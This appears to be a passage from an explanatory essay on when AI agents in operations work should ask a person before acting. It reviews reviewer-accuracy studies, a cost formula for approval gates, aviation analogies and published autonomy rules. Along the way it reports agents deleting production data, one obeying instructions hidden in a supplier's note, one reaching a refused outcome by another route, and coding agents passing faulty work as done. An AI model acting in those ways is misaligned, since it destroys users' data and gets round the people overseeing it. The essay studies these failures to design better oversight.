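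Three experiments have measured how often people accept both good and bad AI suggestions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. The 34 people whose approval was required for every action allowed these seven 40.3% of the time, and 12 of them approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave volunteers equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could consult ChatGPT while answering questions. In one of their experiments, with 359 people, those who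 consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

The last two columns of this table apply each experiment's rates to the 1,000 requests:

| Experiment | Harmful or wrong, accepted | Harmless or right, accepted | Total approved of 1,000 | Harmful approved of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 936 | 4 |
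| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 913 | 5 or 6 |
| Shaw and Nave | 79.8% | 92.7% | 926 | 8 |

The totals are all close to 93%, but the number of harmful approvals doubles from the first row to the last. None of these rates applies directly to operations. Yan counted a phone call to confirm a flight as going beyond the task, and most people reasonably approved it. Shaw and Nave's participants were accepting answers rather than authorising actions. In the other two experiments, harmful requests were much more common than one in 100, and reviewers who almost never see one may be less alert.

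### Fatigue and automation bias

Some developers report becoming less careful about approving requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. If these reports are accurate, people save their attention for requests that look dangerous, which doesn't help them catch dangerous requests that look routine.

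Knowing about incidents doesn't seem to make developers review actions more carefully. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 70% of developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions.

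Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who switched off approvals because routine confirmations slowed them down. Two of their agents later deleted tables from production databases. Both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything, but with approvals off, no control would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

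A reviewer who isn't tired can still show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it adequately. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. Because that figure averages all six cases, the loss on the three with errors was probably nearer 28 points. The other doctors' advice was correct, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none.

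Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but how much it helps varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Pathologists did much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), abandoning a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, though the advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in even fewer (29). Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong advice on easy identification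 tasks.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on explaining AI to its users, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Expertise may partly explain the difference. All four studies that didn't find it had tested experts on their own kind of work, while many of the others had paid online workers to do tasks they knew little about. An on-call engineer judging a familiar database should therefore do better than most of the people in these experiments. But the engineer has less of that advantage with unfamiliar faults, which are the ones an agent is most likely to get wrong.

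Incentives and effort also affect how often people reject or correct an AI's mistakes. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, Shaw and Nave found that small payments and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers people rejected from 20% to 42%. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking AI-made labels corrected fewer of them when they had to supply the right value themselves. An approval form that requires a written reason to refuse but only a click to approve probably discourages refusals in the same way.

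Some products now let another model, instead of a person, approve routine requests, but Anthropic warns that its version is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### What a reviewer needs

Even an attentive engineer can't judge a request that leaves out important facts. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note, copies raw invoice rows into a file, and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would disclose forbidden data.

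Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information helps. They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request and collected 960 decisions:

| What the request showed | Unsafe approved | Safe approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
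| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% after the last change could be chance, since only 20 people saw each version. The last change also made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where each group approved seven of 30.

Better-designed approval requests take about twice as long to review. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 of them would take more than nine hours. If only eight of the 1,000 are for irreversible actions, the share Anthropic found among tool calls, reviewing just those in detail would take under five minutes. The operator still has to identify the eight correctly. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, which is too many if each one could destroy the only copy of something.

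For the shop's full disk, a reviewer needs five things to judge a proposed deletion:

| What the reviewer needs | An inadequate request | A useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target | "Old audit records" | The server, table and dates, with a label showing that this is the production database |
| Predicted effect | "Frees disk space" | Removes 40 million records and frees 200 gigabytes, enough for ten hours at the current rate |
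| Evidence for the diagnosis | "Audit records are filling the disk" | Audit records explain 4 of the 20 gigabytes an hour, and nothing yet explains the other 16 |
| Recovery route | Not mentioned | No copy exists, or a named copy exists and somebody has tested restoring it |
| Enough time | "Approve within 60 seconds" | The disk will last until eight o'clock, and the agent will not act without an answer |

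An approval request should take the action's target and recovery route from the database or cloud service, not from the agent's description. The PocketOS agent thought it was deleting a test volume, so a request in its own words would probably have repeated the mistake. Hossain and colleagues' design records the commands the agent issues and ignores its account of them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether people can undo an action and how, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation when they can't.

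Reviewers also have to use the time they are given. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the supplied checks. The programmers found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking.

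The programmers' confidence was a poor guide, since in 79% of the misses with a confidence rating, they were 4 or 5 out of 5 confident that the code met every requirement. People who often used agents did no better than people who seldom did, which counts against the idea that experienced users develop an instinct for when to step in. Skill in the programming language did help. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

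When the reviewer refuses a command, the refusal should also rule out reaching the same outcome another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one programmer who had turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. An engineer who refuses to let the shop's agent delete audit records one month at a time doesn't want it to empty the whole table instead.

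### Approving actions, approving plans and watching

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. More than half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents check the result after the agent has finished. This can catch bad code, but it is too late to prevent the deletion of data that has no other copy. To prevent that, a person has to refuse to approve the action or a plan that contains it, or interrupt the action.

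When each action needs approval, the reviewer decides at the last safe moment and can see the current state of the system. This approach also produces the most requests, and each request shows only one step. Restarting the replica, disconnecting it and deleting its saved data may each look reasonable, but together they remove the shop's only spare copy of its orders.

Approving a whole plan lets the engineer see the steps together. The shop's agent might propose to throttle writes, copy last year's audit records to another disk, check the copy and then delete the originals. The engineer then makes one careful decision instead of four quick ones, but makes it before anyone knows how the early steps will turn out. If the copy fails and the agent carries on, it will delete the only records, which the engineer agreed to on the assumption that there would be a copy. Agents also change their plans,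 as Claude Code did partway through deleting Grigorev's duplicates.

A second approval just before the deletion deals with both problems. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends showing a preview of the plan before consequential work begins and asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. People seem willing to accept a few confirmations. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred confirmations at selected points to a single one at the end, and these saved the most time when the agent went wrong early. The experiment tested convenience and speed, so it doesn't show that people reject harmful actions more often this way.

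Having a person watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary causes the least delay and can work well when things happen slowly. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated web pages with manipulative designs. Supervision made falling for the manipulation less likely in 14 of 16 tasks, often because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

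Interruption can save data only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the action < time the action takes

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. An engineer who glanced at the agent's screen every 30 seconds would entirely miss a deletion that short about 70% of the time (21 ÷ 30). An engineer who saw it start would still have to recognise the target as production. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people given the shortest requests and nothing else to do took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide. GitLab's engineer noticed his own mistake almost at once and was still too late to save most of the data.

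A stop button halts the agent, but if the agent has already sent the delete command to a cloud host, the host will still delete the volume. Interruption is much more useful for work that takes minutes or hours, such as copying a large database or installing a new release on one server at a time. A waiting period like the one Railway has added gives people time to interrupt a deletion too.

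## When should an agent be allowed to act without asking?

Approval always takes time and stops only some harmful actions. Whether an agent should have to ask depends on how much harm the reviewer is likely to prevent and how much harm the delay would cause.

### A rule for the approval gate

Suppose nobody dealt with the shop's disk overnight. It is now full, customers can't order, and the agent proposes deleting last year's audit records. Five quantities matter:

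- *q* is the chance that the proposed action is harmful
- *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- *c* is the cost of the outage per minute
- *t* is the review time in minutes, including the time it takes to wake the engineer

If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it asks first, the expected loss falls to *q* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but the shop also pays *c* × *t* for the wait. Ignoring mistaken refusals, the gate therefore pays when

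*q* × *r* × *L* > *c* × *t*

With invented values, let *q* be 0.05 and *r* be 0.6. The outage costs $400 a minute and a review takes 20 minutes, so waiting costs $8,000. The result depends on whether the shop has another copy of the records:

| | No other copy | Copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a harmful deletion | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss the gate prevents | $15,000 | $600 |
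| Cost of waiting | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Net result of the gate | $7,000 gain | $7,400 loss |
| Lowest *r* at which the gate pays | 0.32 | None |

When the loss is irreversible, the approval gate is worth its cost if the reviewer catches at least 32% of harmful requests. Reviewers in the approval experiments caught from about 20% to 76%, so a badly designed request could make the gate not worth its cost even in this case. When the loss is recoverable, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $1,000 of expected loss, much less than the cost of the wait.

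The formula also shows the benefit of reducing *L*. Copying the 200 gigabytes of audit records to another disk at 200 megabytes a second takes about 17 minutes and costs about $6,700 in lost orders. If the agent then deletes the originals without asking, the total expected cost is about $7,700, compared with $18,000 for asking first without a copy and $25,000 for deleting at once. The copy also protects the shop from mistakes that the engineer would have missed.

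Waghmare and Sufi simulated this approach with recorded agent runs. Of 59 actions that added text to a file, 15 met their conditions for saving a copy beforehand, and all 15 files could be restored exactly. But 14 of those 15 actions came from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions. Saving a copy lets an agent skip the approval request even if its action is illegitimate, so it should replace approval only where restoring the copy would undo all the harm.

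### Wrongful refusals and uncertain odds

Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. Let *w* be the chance of that and *D* the cost of finding another fix. The gate then pays when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *w* × *D*

Suppose the engineer refuses 10% of harmless requests, about the rate among volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and each mistaken refusal prolongs the outage by 30 minutes. This adds $1,140 to the cost of the gate. The net gain from gating the irreversible deletion falls to about $5,900, and the engineer now has to catch 37% of harmful requests for the gate to break even.

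*q* is harder to estimate. With these figures, the gate is worthwhile if more than about 3% of the proposed deletions are harmful. If engineers have checked 50 proposals and found no harmful ones, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. They would need about 100 harmless proposals in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 3%. The shop has 60 incidents a year, so collecting that many would take more than a year and a half even if the agent proposed a deletion in every one, and a model update could make the earlier results irrelevant.

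Multiplying an average *q* by an average *r* can also be misleading, because a fault that confuses the agent may confuse the engineer too. Suppose half the shop's incidents are familiar and half are not:

| Kind of fault | *q* | *r* | Expected loss the gate prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.01 | 0.9 | $4,500 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.09 | 0.3 | $13,500 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.6 | $9,000 |

The averages of *q* and *r* are unchanged, but the gate prevents $9,000 of expected loss per request instead of $15,000. When waiting costs $8,000, the shop would do better to require approval only for unfamiliar faults.

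Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this overlap in software security, where one AI model may write code and another check it. The measure, ρ, divides the share of flaws that get past the checker by the share that would get past if the two sets of mistakes were unrelated. In the shop's case, 3.2% of all requests are harmful and get through, compared with the 2% (0.05 × 0.4) expected if the engineer's misses were unrelated to the agent's mistakes, so ρ is 1.6. The operator can estimate ρ by planting harmful requests that did not come from the agent and comparing how often engineers miss those with how often they miss the agent's own harmful requests.

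Besides causing delay, unnecessary requests can lower *r*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and describes two guards for the same coding agent, where the one with more oversight has the worse outcome. If requests about recoverable actions tired the shop's engineer enough to lower *r* from 0.6 to 0.5, reviewing each irreversible action would provide $2,500 less protection.

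These calculations all compare average losses. A shop that would go bankrupt if it lost $500,000 should make its agent ask for approval even when acting at once has a slightly lower average loss.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have long studied the value of delaying irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Development is permanent, but a preserved wilderness can still be developed later. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

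Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. All three are present if the shop's engineer can find out within 20 minutes whether the law requires the shop to keep the audit records. If nobody can find out before the decision is due, waiting only prolongs the outage.

The gate formula is a simple case of the same idea. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning while a choice stays open from the net value of postponing the choice. For the irreversible deletion, the value of learning is the $15,000 of expected loss that review prevents. Subtracting the cost of waiting leaves $7,000, the net value of postponing the deletion.

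Waiting is also worthwhile only up to a point. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that this kind of option value can't exceed the value of the information itself. Knowing for certain whether the deletion is harmful would be worth at most $25,000 to the shop, so at $400 a minute, a review longer than about an hour would cost more than it could be worth.

That paper adds that some of its conclusions change when the choice isn't all-or-nothing. The decision about the deletion also changes if only some of the records can be deleted. One month of last year's audit records takes up about 17 gigabytes, enough space for 50 minutes of normal use. If the shop is certain it no longer needs January's records, deleting only those would restart orders and leave time to decide about the rest.

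### Holding actions

It is usually better to take a reversible holding action, which makes waiting cheap by keeping the situation from getting worse while people diagnose the fault. Adding 200 gigabytes of storage would let customers order again and give the shop ten more hours. If slow pages still cost $20 a minute until someone fixes the cause, a 20-minute review costs $400 instead of $8,000. The gate is then worth its cost even for the recoverable deletion, where it prevents $600 of expected loss. For the irreversible deletion, the engineer could spend several hours on the diagnosis, which should also raise *r*.

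Letting an agent take some actions without asking can give engineers more time to decide about actions that can't be undone, which is a good reason to allow it. For example, if an agent can add storage at two in the morning without asking, the engineer has time to make a better decision about deletion, which might otherwise have to be made under pressure.

A holding action must be reversible and preserve the evidence, so an agent should not restart the database before someone has saved the list of running queries. Repeating a holding action can also do harm, as when an agent keeps adding storage and the fault stays hidden. Du and colleagues recommend limiting how often agents may issue commands, approving only certain classes of command, and letting the human operator override the agent immediately. They want tools to enforce the physical safety limits, because nobody should rely on the agent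 to do so. The shop could similarly set the storage tool to block a second increase until an engineer has looked at the first.

Sometimes every option, including doing nothing, destroys something before anyone can learn more. Suppose an intruder's program is encrypting the shop's database, and more data is lost every minute. Switching off the server stops the encryption, but it may also erase the key from the server's memory, and without the key the data already encrypted can't be recovered. The operator has to choose which irreversible loss to risk, and the person or machine that can choose well in the time available should have the authority to do so.

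### Rejected take-offs

An aircraft speeding down a runway is a clear example. If an engine fails, the pilot can brake or continue the take-off, but can't pause. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which pilots calculate for each take-off. From V1 onwards, they should take off and then make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop.

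The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin braking (Inagaki, *Adaptive Automation*, 2003). A burst tyre or a bird strike can look like an engine failure, and the alert can be false.

Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. It assumes that the sensor can raise a false alert, that the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and that wrong or late decisions have costs that depend on the circumstances. The model then compares the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does, given that an alert has sounded. It leads to three results:

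1. Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
2. Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
3. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

Inagaki concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say. Because a correct decision to brake is useless once it is too late to stop, this argument holds even if the computer's judgement is no better than the pilot's, as long as the computer acts in time.

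A better display helps the pilot, but Inagaki reports that improving the display was not enough to match the accuracy people and automation achieved when authority could pass between them. A pilot who sees an "engine failure" message has to take time to work out that it means stop before V1 and go after it. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" directly, and it worked better than a conventional display.

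The experiment supports part of the argument, but the three results are proofs about a model and hold only if its assumptions are true. A computer would be a poor choice at any speed if it often mistook a burst tyre for an engine failure.

Letting a machine act without approval can save time in slower emergencies too. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a nuclear plant's procedure for a burst steam-generator tube. It compared three levels of the ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer waits for approval, at level 6 it acts unless someone objects, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, and level 7 was best for the operator's workload. These results support removing the approval step to save time or effort, but they don't show which level would prevent the most harm.

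### Warning a person or acting for them

A machine that detects danger can warn the person instead of taking over. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared the two options for a car whose driver hasn't noticed that the vehicle ahead is braking hard. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer detects the danger, the computer detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver responds properly. Automatic braking needs only the first two. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7 for these three conditions, a warning prevents 65% of such accidents (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7) and automatic braking prevents 93%.

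Both systems raise false alarms equally often in this model, but a false alarm does more harm when the machine acts on it. An unnecessary warning annoys the driver, while unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. Safe situations are also far more common than emergencies, so even a low rate of false alarms can cause more harm than automatic braking prevents. The comparison therefore supports letting the machine act only when detection is very accurate or a false alarm does little harm, and an agent that deletes data after a wrong diagnosis meets neither condition.

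### The jet that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is an example of machine authority that meets both conditions. The US Air Force and its partners developed it for fighter pilots who lose consciousness under high acceleration or become disoriented. When a collision with the ground is imminent, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot (Lyons, Ho et al., *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). Earlier systems only gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot can't act on and a conscious one may misunderstand.

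The designers required the system to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to prevent the collision, in that order of priority. Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and they would soon do so if it kept interrupting them, leaving them unprotected.

To avoid needless interruptions, the developers asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up at the limit of their comfort. This showed the latest moment at which a pilot would still want to be in control. The time between that moment and the last chance to clear the ground is called the nuisance budget. If the system acts within that time, a conscious pilot has already had all the time they would normally use. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

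Collisions with the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the developers say the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The number of rescues is partly a matter of judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three incidents with another jet, the F-22, as rescues by the software, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. These counts also leave out any pilots who took greater risks because they expected the system to save them, a danger Lyons and colleagues raise.

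This is strong evidence for letting a machine act without permission, but not for letting it take irreversible actions. The pull-up that prevents an irreversible crash lasts a few seconds and leaves the pilot free to continue the flight, so in that respect Auto-GCAS is a holding action. It also has to settle only one narrow question, using the aircraft's position and a terrain map, and its developers tested it extensively in flight. An agent deciding whether to delete audit records has to diagnose an open-ended fault and may lack information about a legal duty to keep them.

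The shop could still copy the idea of a nuisance budget. At two in the morning, the disk is six hours from full. If throttling takes effect within five minutes and an engineer would normally have dealt with the disk by half past seven, the agent could wait for instructions until then and throttle writes on its own if nobody has replied. The engineer would have nearly all the available time to respond, and if they slept through the alert, the shop would be slow but still running.

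### Published rules for AI agents

Several recent works propose rules for deciding when an agent may act alone. The rules all require more oversight for irreversible actions, but they differ on whether a harmful delay can justify skipping that oversight.

The simplest rule comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). An agent must ask if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a budget. The rule is easy to program, but it doesn't account for the harm a delay could cause or the quality of the review. The first test also depends on a good estimate of success, and agents often declare success too early.

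*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval as an optimisation problem. Let *a* be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, *k* the cost of one review and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. A factor β makes the harm grow as errors spread through other unreviewed work. The cost per action is then

(1 − *a*) × *k* + *a* × *h* × (1 + β*a*)

If errors don't spread, β is zero, and the operator should review every action when *h* is greater than *k* and none when it is smaller. This is the gate formula with a perfect reviewer, since *h* is *q* × *L* and *k* is *c* × *t*. If errors do spread and *h* is smaller than *k*, the best share to leave unreviewed is

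*a* = (*k* − *h*) / (2β*h*)

or every action if this comes to more than 1. In the book's example, harm is a third of the review cost and the best share is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions even though a single review isn't worth its cost. This is a useful argument for spot checks on small changes that build on one another. But the formula assumes that review catches everything, which makes it too favourable to approval.

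Ghanem's rule is the most complete. It sets the highest permitted level of autonomy from five properties of an action: how serious a mistake would be, how quickly people can undo it, how the time available compares with the time a competent review takes, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. In outline, it works like this:

| Highest level | When it applies | Example |
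|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Undo is automatic and fast, harm is low, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence | Sorting duplicate alerts |
| Autonomy within set limits | There is no time for review, and people can undo the action or check it independently | Blocking a suspicious source, with automatic expiry |
| Approval of each action | Harm is high or undo is poor, and there is time for an informed review | Isolating a live server that has no automatic way back |
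| Advice only | No good check exists, and harm or exposure to attackers is high | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |

Only people may change the limits, accept the remaining risk or switch off a safeguard. If an action falls outside the limits and can't wait for approval, the agent may not take it. This is stricter than the gate formula, which allows an unreviewed deletion if an outage is expensive enough.

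The rule is unclear about irreversible actions, though. Ghanem defines the limited kind of autonomy as covering reversible actions, but the conditions for granting it accept an independent check instead of reversibility. Under the definition, an agent could never delete the shop's only copy of the audit records on its own, but under the conditions it could do so in an emergency if, for example, a separate program had confirmed that every record was past its legal retention date. An operator who adopts the rule should decide in advance which reading applies.

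*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also bases the need for a human decision on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. That makes sense for frequent actions, but an operator will rarely see enough similar irreversible actions to judge the agent's reliability on them.

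### How much of this has been tested?

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, which asks for approval by reversibility class, has the most direct testing of these rules. All 738 checks of its classification rules gave the expected answer, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the program follows them. The replay of recorded runs is more informative, because it also shows how often each rule interrupts harmless work:

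| When the agent must ask | Harmful actions stopped for approval | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before any change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| By reversibility class, with a guard against leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule needed only nine more approval requests than the second. Its advantage comes from how the guard treats web page requests, so it may be smaller where agents don't browse the web. The replay also stops at each approval request, before anyone decides whether to approve it, so these figures don't measure *r*.

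Ghanem reports no new experiment and leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to each organisation. Ghanem hypothesises that, when an agent takes many actions, checking a sample afterwards catches more mistakes than asking a person to approve each one. The research on complacency makes this plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Even if it is true, checking afterwards helps only with actions that people can still undo when they find the mistake.

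In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider evidence on agents that run networks and computer services. They found it comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change configurations or act in a continuous loop. They propose an "operational assurance contract" that lists the tools, evidence, independent checks, spending limits and rollback duties for each level of autonomy. They label the contract as their own synthesis and don't count it as evidence.

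The gate formula follows from comparing two expected losses, so only its inputs have to be measured or estimated. Operators can measure *t* and *c* from past incidents, and *r* from rehearsals with planted requests. They can estimate *q* for common actions, but for rare deletions both *q* and *L* will be largely guesses. If the shop's outage cost $2,000 a minute, then under the formula the agent should delete the only copy without review, because waiting 20 minutes would cost $40,000 and prevent only $15,000 of expected loss. But if the true loss were $2 million instead of $500,000, the gate would prevent $60,000 of expected loss and be worth the wait. An operator who can't rule out the larger figure should keep the gate and spend the money on a faster holding action.

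## Should the agent's authority change while the work is under way?

A fixed permission for each action can't adapt as circumstances change during an incident. At two in the morning, the shop's engineer is asleep and the disk has six hours left. By half past seven, the engineer may be at a desk, but the disk has only half an hour left. Researchers call it adjustable autonomy when authority can move between person and machine during the work. Their experiments suggest that a few planned changes in authority can help people notice failures, but that frequent changes can make performance worse. Most of these experiments used simulations, so wrong decisions destroyed nothing.

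### Who makes the change, and what prompts it

In adaptive automation, the machine changes how much of the work it does, while in adaptable automation, the person makes that change. The arrangement is adaptive if the shop's agent starts answering customers' questions because the engineer has four alerts open, and adaptable if the engineer asks it to. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that researchers use these terms inconsistently, so it is worth checking who makes the change in any particular system.

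Something also has to prompt the change:

| Trigger | Example at the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | The agent takes over routine alerts when the engineer has too many | Workload is hard to measure |
| Performance | The engineer gets the diagnosis back after missing several of the agent's mistakes | It works only after performance has dropped |
| System state | The agent may not fail over while the replica is behind | Somebody must have foreseen the dangerous state |
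| The agent's uncertainty | The agent asks for help when two causes seem equally likely | An agent can be confident and wrong |
| Elapsed time | The agent throttles writes if nobody has replied by half past seven | Waiting doesn't make the agent more competent |

Having too little work can be as harmful as having too much, because people's attention slips when they have little to do. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* therefore describes the aim as keeping people within a band of "proper" workload.

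*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared automation that changes during a task with fixed automation or manual work. On average, changing the automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and the handling of failures by about 0.30, and it reduced workload by about 0.50. The benefits were largest when the changes were triggered by the person's state, such as their workload. They were smallest and least consistent when the changes were triggered by performance, perhaps because people dislike a machine that steps in whenever they make a mistake.

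These averages are rough. Johnson gives a plausible range for each, and all three ranges are exactly 0.50 wide, which is surprising because different sets of studies measured each outcome. The averages also mix adaptive and adaptable systems, so they can't show which is better.

### The office assistants that cancelled meetings

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using Electric Elves, a system that gave each member a software agent named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. Its hardest job was to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. Friday could ask the user, who usually had better information, but the user might not answer, and the others would be waiting in the meeting room.

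*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes a failure in the first version of the agent Friday, which learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues wasted time waiting for a reply that never came. The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself.

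This led to worse mistakes. When the five minutes ran out, one Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. It also cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. One Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The time limit made Friday take the decisions it had learned to leave to its user. An approval request that turns into permission when nobody answers has the same flaw. If the shop's agent asks about a deletion because it is unsure, it will be just as unsure when five minutes pass without an answer and it is allowed to go ahead.

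### A planned sequence for the full disk

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who may decide, how long they have, and when the agent should act to postpone the deadline. They write *H* for the human, *A* for the agent and *D* for a postponing action, so the five-minute rule is *H*(5)*A*.

For the shop's disk, let *E* be the on-call engineer and *S* a second engineer. One possible strategy is *E*(60) *S*(60) *D* *E*(780) *A*, with the times in minutes:

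| Time | Step | What the agent does if nobody has decided yet |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | *E*(60) | Sends its report to the on-call engineer and keeps paging for an hour |
| 03:00 | *S*(60) | Pages the second engineer |
| 04:00 | *D* | Adds 200 gigabytes, so that the disk will be full at 18:00 instead of 08:00 |
| 04:00 | *E*(780) | Returns the decision to the on-call engineer, who has until 17:00 |
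| 17:00 | *A* | Throttles writes and keeps paging |

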